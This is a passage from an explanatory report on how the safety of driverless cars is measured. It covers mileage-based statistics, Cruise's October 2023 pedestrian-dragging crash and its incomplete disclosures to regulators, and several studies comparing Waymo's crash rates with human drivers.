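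If she starts only 10% confident, her odds are 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. Assessors can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same record. After 275 million miles without a death, the sceptical assessor could be only 68% confident that the car was at least as safe as human drivers, while the one who started at 90% could be over 99% confident.

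This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mileage is the only possible evidence, but the difficulty remains. The favourable assessor was already 90% confident before 69 million miles raised that to 95%, so she needs good reasons for her initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation results and simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Ninety per cent confidence that a new car is 100 times as safe as human drivers would still be a bold starting point.

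The method can also be much stricter than RAND's once people have died. After 43 deaths, the assessor who started at 90% would need 79 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method.

Zhao and colleagues also use the method to calculate how much the miles driven before a software update count as evidence after it. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and she needs no more. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million miles without a death, about as many as RAND's 100 cars could drive in ten months. If she is 80% sure, she needs another 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because she trusted the old version's design directly and trusts the new one only by comparison. The same calculation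 applies to a car that moves to a new city.

### Asking an easier question

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure, so some engineers prefer to count crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on the same mailing list, Bishop (2016) pointed out that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could provide enough data in a year to compare their crash rate with the human one. He expected seat belts and airbags to keep preventing deaths in crashes, whoever was driving. Driverless Future adds that a car with few minor crashes will probably have few fatal ones.

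It is plausible that a low crash rate means a low death rate, but this is untested for any new system. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and software could have a different ratio. A car might be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in traffic but poor at recognising pedestrians in the dark, and pedestrians are more likely to die when hit. Crash rates are the best evidence available early on, but a company that converts them into a death rate assumes that its cars fail in the same ways as people.

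Regulators could also require only a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention, to show that a fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the permitted margin is 10% and the fleet is really 20% safer, their formula gives about 5 billion miles for deaths instead of 11 billion, and about 29 million for crashes instead of 65 million. This helps with crashes, but no company could drive 5 billion miles before releasing its cars.

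Companies can cover the required distance in simulation. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, enough to measure a death rate to within 20% if simulated miles were as good as real ones. Companies also use scenario tests, which recreate chosen dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, in simulation or on a track. One such test may reveal more about a system's safety than thousands of uneventful miles.

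Zhao and colleagues find that neither scenario tests nor miles driven always work better. Scenario tests are good for finding faults, but a company that passes 10,000 of them doesn't know its crash rate unless it also knows how often each situation occurs on the road. The company also has no clear rule for when to stop testing, and the results depend on how closely the simulation matches real traffic. Miles on representative roads include situations as often as they really occur, so they are better for estimating risk but slower at finding rare faults.

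Detailed records make any of these methods more useful. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that decides when a car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log that lists only "failures" doesn't distinguish between the two. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can become dangerously overconfident.

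### More cars, after release

In the exchange with Strigini, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's 400-year figure "just silly", because it assumes only 100 cars. He correctly calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, already close to the 65 million that RAND's crash comparison requires.

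Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before mass release, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars is a mass release. He compared this with aviation, where accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe. But regulators certifying a new type must judge whether it will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

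Kalra and Paddock accept that some uncertainty will remain at release, and they recommend pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version, in which a company starts with a small fleet and expands it only as safe driving justifies more confidence. A small fleet limits the harm a bad system can do, but it takes longer to find out that the system is bad. With RAND's 100 cars, a system ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths a year on average, and would still have a 9% chance of causing none in its first year.

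## Cruise's driverless miles and the crash of October 2023

In 2020 Kyle Vogt promised that Cruise would compare its cars with human drivers once the cars were ready. By 2023, when he was chief executive, Cruise's cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Cruise (2023) announced that over those miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, 92% fewer collisions in which they were the main cause, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

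### The human drivers in the comparison

The human figures came from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Between 2016 and 2018, institutes at the University of Michigan (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech recorded 5.6 million miles of their driving, leaving out some faster roads. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national statistics were no use for this purpose because they cover only crashes reported to the police and don't break mileage down by type of location.

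The study was a serious attempt to solve that problem, but it was not independent of Cruise. General Motors (GM), which owned about 79% of Cruise, took part, and a GM subsidiary supplied many of the cars. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, Cruise also developed the statistical model that combined the two institutes' data and corrected for missed crashes. The resulting baseline was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles.

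Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023), a press release from 27 September, then raised the three figures to 65%, 94% and 74%. The cars' record had not changed. All of the improvement came from a higher estimate of how often human drivers have collisions. Cruise had first assumed one about every 20,000 miles, or 50 per million miles, and 54% fewer than 50 is 23. The new estimate was 64.9 per million miles, and 65% fewer than that is also 23.

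Cruise had listed 36 collisions in its first million miles, so it seems to have left about 13 out of the comparison. It said it had adjusted for its cars' ability to detect lighter contacts than the study could. The adjustment is fair in principle, but Cruise decided which collisions to leave out. With all 36 included, its cars would have had 45% fewer collisions than the revised baseline.

The other two claims rest on very few events. By the same backward calculation, Cruise must have counted about three collisions with a meaningful risk of injury and about two in which its car was the main cause. If collisions occur at random, three in a million miles is consistent with a collision rate anywhere from 25% to 95% lower than the human drivers' rate.

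Cruise also used different methods to assign blame to its own cars and to human drivers. It investigated each of its own collisions and decided who had contributed more, but it assumed that human drivers were the main cause of half of theirs. A company that reviews its own collisions may be quick to notice the other driver's mistakes. In rear-end collisions, for example, people usually blame the driver behind even if the car in front braked for no reason. NHTSA investigated Cruise over complaints of inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

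Cruise acknowledged that its record was at an early stage of gaining statistical power, but still called it "compelling evidence". Its advertising was less cautious. *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023) describes full-page newspaper advertisements that Cruise ran that July, headed "Humans are terrible drivers". They put the previous year's 42,795 American road deaths next to the claim of 92% fewer collisions. But average American drivers would have only about a 1% chance of a fatal crash in a million miles, so Cruise's record contained almost no information about deaths.

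### Blocked streets

The advertisements appeared shortly before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, voted on whether to let Cruise expand in San Francisco. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, called the cars "unproven and unsafe". Her evidence was mostly about disruption to police, firefighters and traffic, which Cruise's collision figures did not cover.

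The city had been complaining about this for months. In January, *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) reported that both companies' cars were breaking road rules and causing traffic mayhem. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the reported incidents were concentrated on downtown streets, bus and cycle routes, and the streets with the most serious crashes. The city's transport authority thought it was hearing about only a fraction of the stops, because most reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

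The CPUC approved the expansion in August 2023. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

Only the collision with the fire engine would count in a crash rate. A stopped car that delays an ambulance may harm the patient without any crash. A developer can even improve its crash rate by making its cars stop in any uncertain situation, which obstructs everyone else on the street. Human drivers block streets too, and without a rate for either group nobody could say how much worse the driverless cars were. The immobilisation reports that California introduced in 2026 fill part of this gap.

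### The crash

At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

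Cruise (2024) later filed reports of two investigations with the CPUC, a legal review by Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car started to brake and steer about a quarter of a second before the impact, but this slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped about 1.8 seconds after first touching her.

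The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then moved forward, reaching 7.7 mph, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

Exponent traced the second movement to the software's error about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered a collision with the side of the car. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

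The car stopped the second time because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction, not because it had recognised a person underneath. Vogt reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

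### Why a million miles did not reveal the fault

Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If a crash like it occurs once every 10 million miles on average, a fleet would have a 90% chance of driving one million miles without one, and a 61% chance of driving five million.

Even these figures overstate how much the faulty software had been tested. The software chose between stopping and pulling over only after a collision, so almost none of Cruise's miles tested it. Five of the 36 collisions in the first million miles involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle, and the Cruise car was stationary in all five. The record therefore contained no evidence of what a moving Cruise car would do after hitting a person.

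A few track tests with a dummy lying in the road would have produced more evidence on this point than the million miles. They might still have missed this fault, because it depended on the position of the woman's leg and an error in the map.

The crash would also have made little difference to Cruise's published percentages. It would have added one collision with an injury, but the police considered the Nissan driver most at fault, so the Cruise car would probably not have counted as the main cause under Cruise's definition. Cruise could have kept its claim of 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main cause, even though the car's software alone made it drive on.

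### What Cruise showed and told

Quinn Emanuel found that by the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. Cruise also had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. Staff planned to play this video to officials and wait for questions, without raising the dragging themselves.

The plan failed in the first three meetings, with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. The presenter's internet connection kept faltering, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon he played the video without trouble to the city's transport, police and fire officials. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it, and Cruise confirmed that it was.

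Journalists saw a shorter video that left out the dragging. Cruise also told them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Its press team wrote that statement before learning that the car had moved again, but kept giving it to reporters for hours after senior staff knew it was wrong.

NHTSA received the full video on the afternoon of 3 October. Its crash-reporting order also requires a written account of what happens after a crash, and Cruise's first two reports omitted the dragging. A paralegal prepared both with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Cruise added the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

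How much of the video the DMV saw is still disputed. The department said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to. It considered the question secondary because nobody disputed that Cruise never told the department that its car had dragged someone.

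On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation because of the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then halted driverless operation nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. On the morning of the suspension, before the DMV announced it, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told analysts that Cruise's cars had "far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023). Even if she was right, a low collision rate would not have addressed either of the DMV's reasons for the suspension.

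### The review and the federal settlements

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Cruise accepted the conclusions and announced that its chief executive and several other leaders had left.

The review is detailed, drawing on 88 interviews and more than 200,000 documents, but Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients. The firm did not interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The review also includes some awkward second-hand evidence from employees, who recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging.

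Fortune (2024) reported in January that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November, under a deferred prosecution agreement, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

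The admission is about a written report, so it doesn't settle what Cruise intended in the meetings of 3 October. It goes further than Quinn Emanuel, which had treated the omissions from the written reports as a failure of supervision. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

### Help from a distance

The investigations after the crash also drew attention to the remote assistants who helped Cruise's cars from an office in Arizona. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles. At that rate, a million driverless miles would include 200,000 to 250,000 sessions.

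Vogt replied that cars were receiving help for 2 to 4% of their driverless time. He wrote that many sessions were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed, and that the car often resolved the problem before anyone looked at it. In other, longer sessions, an assistant guided the car through a difficult situation. Cruise said the assistants gave the cars information about where to go but did not drive them.

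If this description is accurate, a remote session is not equivalent to a test driver grabbing the wheel, because an assistant who needs several seconds to understand a scene can't prevent a collision that develops in one second. In the October crash, for example, Cruise told the DMV that an assistant was connected when the car began to drag the woman, but that the car moved on its own and the assistant gave no input until the car had stopped. According to an interviewer's notes, one assistant remembered seeing and hearing "the bumps".

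A driverless mile is therefore a mile without anyone in the car to brake or steer in an emergency, which makes it better evidence of how the car handles sudden hazards than a mile with a test driver. It is weaker evidence that the car can manage alone, because the company can count the mile as driverless even if a remote worker told the car how to get past a building site. Remote help can also prevent some crashes by keeping a car that can't interpret its surroundings from making a dangerous manoeuvre, and it gets stopped cars moving before they block a street for long. If the fleet grew faster than the remote staff, or the data connection failed, the fleet's record could get worse without any change in the software.

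California's disengagement reports never counted this kind of help. Cruise reported one disengagement every 28,520 miles in 2020, when its test drivers were aboard. The two rates measure different things, but someone who saw only the disengagement rate could not have known how often the later driverless service would request human help.

### Forty-one crashes without a mileage

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They were certain about 27 and classed the other 14 as "maybe". Thirty-two of the 41 crashes happened in San Francisco. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no mileage data for it, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

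Cruise published some mileage totals, including its first million driverless miles and the five million miles of "total driving" it cited after the crash. Neither total can be matched to the 41 crashes. The first ends in February 2023, and 38 of the crashes happened that year. The second may include miles with test drivers, and Cruise did not break it down by city.

If all five million miles were driverless, 41 crashes would be 8.2 per million miles. That is about one-eighth of the ride-hail baseline of 64.9, but more than three times the police-reported rate of 2.4 for human drivers in San Francisco. The ride-hail baseline includes very minor crashes, which makes Cruise look too good by comparison. The police-reported rate probably has the opposite effect, because it leaves out unreported crashes and Cruise drove mostly on dense city streets.

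If only three million of the miles were driverless, the rate would be 13.7. Cruise would have needed about 17 million driverless miles to match the police baseline, far more than it had reported. The count therefore gives some reason to doubt Cruise's claim to be safer than human drivers. To test the claim properly, researchers would need Cruise's driverless mileage for each city and month.

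## Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, which they could not do for Cruise. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had enough crashes over that distance to support conclusions about injuries. Studies using police records, insurance claims and federal crash reports have all found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

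### From 7.1 million miles to 271 million

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's researchers. In 2024 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

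Waymo now updates the comparison every few months. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 170 million miles, and 92% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. At 271 million miles, the figures on Waymo's safety data page were 82% and 95%. The table gives approximate counts calculated from that page.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
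|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. Three is a small count, and if crashes occur at random, it is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also be too low, because Waymo checks each case against the police report and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one. Even so, Waymo would need to have missed about 40 serious crashes before the difference from human drivers could plausibly be chance.

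These totals combine every version of the software. A worked example on the same page uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting both figures from the latest totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The drop is too large to be chance. Better software may explain it, but Waymo also entered new areas and has revised its methods. Either way, the overall average probably makes the current cars look slightly worse than they are.

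### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because people crash more often per mile in dense districts than in quiet ones.

For injury crashes, Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 to account for these crashes raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

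The adjustment for place has a much larger effect, at least in San Francisco. Waymo's baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. A study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the region. Dividing by 0.68 raises that to 1.87, still little more than a quarter of Waymo's baseline. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same calculation gives 1.96 and 2.54, almost identical to Waymo's baselines of 1.95 and 2.49.

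The San Francisco figures seem to differ mainly because they cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other nearby cities, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's choice is better in principle, since a robotaxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model that few readers will check. With the institute's regional rate for San Francisco and Waymo's own baselines elsewhere, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71%.

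A human baseline can also be wrong because it counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet with exactly the human crash rate would appear over 70% worse than human drivers.

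The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out how to compare crash rates fairly. It recommends reconciling the different reporting rules for people and companies, matching the places and conditions in which they drive, and stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system goes a million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both improve on people by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

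Waymo says its research follows the checklist, but this is the company's own assessment. Several Waymo researchers helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS, so the two groups have worked together. They still used different methods, and anyone can download Waymo's crash list, mileage and baseline data to repeat its calculation.

### Insurance claims

Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare its claims for damage and injury to third parties with those of human drivers. Insurance claims can include crashes that the police never hear about. They also give some indication of who was responsible, because someone who runs into a stationary car can't normally claim against its owner.

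The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that the second study found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be from 71% to 99%.

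The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar features. These drivers had fewer claims than average, but Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than they did. Comparing a new robotaxi with a mix of new and old cars could give the software credit for the car's other safety equipment, but this result suggests that this effect is small.

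### The insurance institute's study

The IIHS, which American insurers fund, studies how to reduce crashes and the losses from them. Its July 2026 study is the most useful check on Waymo's figures because Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves which crashes to count.

Of the 977 separate incidents in the federal data up to the end of 2024, the researchers removed 239 because a person was driving, the incident was not on a public road, or they did not consider it a crash. Two more reports were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

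All three researchers then read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If two of them agreed, they used that answer, and they discussed the remaining cases. They always classed a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, or 22% of the total, and counted both groups as reportable to avoid favouring the robotaxis.

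Sixty-four of those 159 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles across 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles across 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% lower.

The table shows the results by city. The ranges in the last column are based on the assumptions that crashes occur at random and that the human rates are exact.

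| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

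The Austin result is based on two crashes, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how Waymo drives there. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage is statistically significant but could be very small. The regional baseline is probably part of the reason, because it covers people driving all around the bay, while Waymo's cars were mostly in the city itself.

If human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, their crash rate would have been 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. This adjustment matters because Waymo's overall rate could have been lower simply because it drove more of its miles in a city where everyone crashes less.

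The estimate of 222 billion miles for human drivers is somewhat uncertain. Between 2023 and 2024, the official mileage estimate rose 29% for San Francisco and fell 19% for Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage, but they checked and found that these changes did not affect the conclusions.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less common, and injury crashes were 81% less common.

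The study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data include nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with an expected 65. This is much better evidence, but it depends on Waymo's own baseline and excludes crashes in which the cyclist was unhurt.

### Judgement calls, mileage and empty cars

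The 68% figure depends on how the researchers classified Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. They counted 64 and excluded the other 308 as too minor. Average human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents, or 45%. If they had counted only the 25 crashes they were sure about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

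The researchers probably dismissed some crashes that the police heard about. Among the incidents from all companies that they coded as too minor, 16% of the reports mentioned police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's 308 such incidents, adding those crashes would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 44%. But the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers were sure about, which suggests that the researchers were sometimes too strict with Waymo. They conclude that their estimate is conservative overall.

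Companies write the crash accounts in the federal reports, and they can leave out details that show whether a crash was reportable. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, to code the reports using written rules for what a reasonable person would report. It labelled 27% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 22%. But it also labelled 46% of the crashes in which a company had named a police agency as not reportable, because the company had left the police out of its written account. Researchers who rely on these accounts will therefore miss some reportable crashes, even if they read carefully.

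Waymo also supplies the mileage, and nobody outside the company has a complete independent record of it. But Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if the company had driven fewer than 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million it reported. California's new mileage reports should allow at least a partial check.

Some of the Waymos that crashed had no one inside to be hurt, which makes the injury comparison less clear. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone aboard. If every Waymo had been occupied and people had been hurt at the same rate as in the occupied ones, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Both figures include injuries of unknown severity, so they differ from the study's 81% reduction. Waymo replies that its data include injuries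 to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied. This is a fairly good reply, because Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

A robotaxi may drive several miles empty to collect a passenger, while a person driving to work is in the car for every mile. Waymo doesn't publish its share of empty miles, but if half were empty, it would have 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger aboard, only 37% below the human rate. Waymo would compare better with human taxis, which also drive some miles without passengers.

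At least one bias probably makes Waymo look worse in this comparison. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, but neither the institute nor Waymo could adjust for this because the human mileage data don't include the time of day.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But IIHS warned that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The study recommends that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and that it keep a single record for each crash.

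### A comparison without mileage

Jang worked around the missing mileage data by studying the types of crashes driverless cars have instead of the number. The method needs only crash reports, so it can include Cruise and other companies. It compares the mix of crashes in the federal reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024.

Two differences appeared under every definition of a serious crash that Jang used. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

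A smaller share of one type of crash does not necessarily mean fewer crashes of that type. If a fleet hit poles as often as people did but had three times as many collisions of every other kind, poles would account for a smaller share of its crashes. The mix is informative here mainly because it is consistent with the studies that use mileage, in which Waymo's researchers and the IIHS both found especially large reductions in single-vehicle crashes per mile.

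Jang also compared how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end collisions. An ordinary rear-end collision has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. Driverless cars struck another car only about once for every eight times they were struck. The estimate relies on cars being struck in proportion to how much they drive. If a robotaxi often brakes for no reason, more people will run into it, and it will seem better at avoiding other cars than it is. The IIHS result makes this unlikely to be the main explanation, since Waymo's cars were, if anything, hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers.

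The finding about turns is less certain. The federal form has no field for whether one vehicle turned across another's path, so Jang could not measure how often the AI model identified such crashes correctly. A cross-check against the vehicles' recorded movements supported the finding in most but not all versions of the analysis.

Jang's paper also shows that using tows to identify serious crashes, as researchers often do, can mislead. Companies tow automated cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. The federal reports include 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, driverless cars seemed to have more than ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes. No such crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

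### Whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people

None of the driverless crashes reported up to the end of 2024 was fatal. That was weak evidence of safety, because human drivers are involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, which is only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result. At least two fatal crashes involving its cars are public. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo was empty and stopped at a red light, according to *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. In the second, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw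 him into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

Waymo counts about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so the number of fatal crashes through June 2026 is two or three, unless some are still among its "unknown" cases.

Average human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over this distance, but by chance they would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. A count of two is compatible with a fatal crash rate from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. With three, the range is from 90% below to 47% above. Waymo may well be preventing deaths, but its record does not yet prove it. Waymo has driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that distance would be enough proof only for a fleet with no deaths.

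The comparison is also rougher than these ranges suggest. The human rate comes from 2021 to 2024, while Waymo drove most of its miles later. The human rate covers four urban areas and is weighted heavily toward Phoenix and Los Angeles, while Waymo's total includes Atlanta and a much larger share of San Francisco. The institute's areas are wider than the ones Waymo serves and may include more fast suburban roads, where crashes are more often fatal. If the human rate is lower on the streets Waymo serves, Waymo's record is less impressive.

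Both the human rate and Waymo's count rightly include crashes that someone else caused, so one more death can change the result even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death falls outside the comparison because it happened after June and in a city that Waymo's data don't yet cover.

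If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is a third of the human rate, it would need to drive about 480 million miles to have an 85% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so they could reach that distance around the middle of 2027.

The evidence on deaths is still indirect. Waymo's low count of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software could prevent many deaths that people now cause. But the simulation includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't show whether the software would cause other deaths.

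### What the average leaves out

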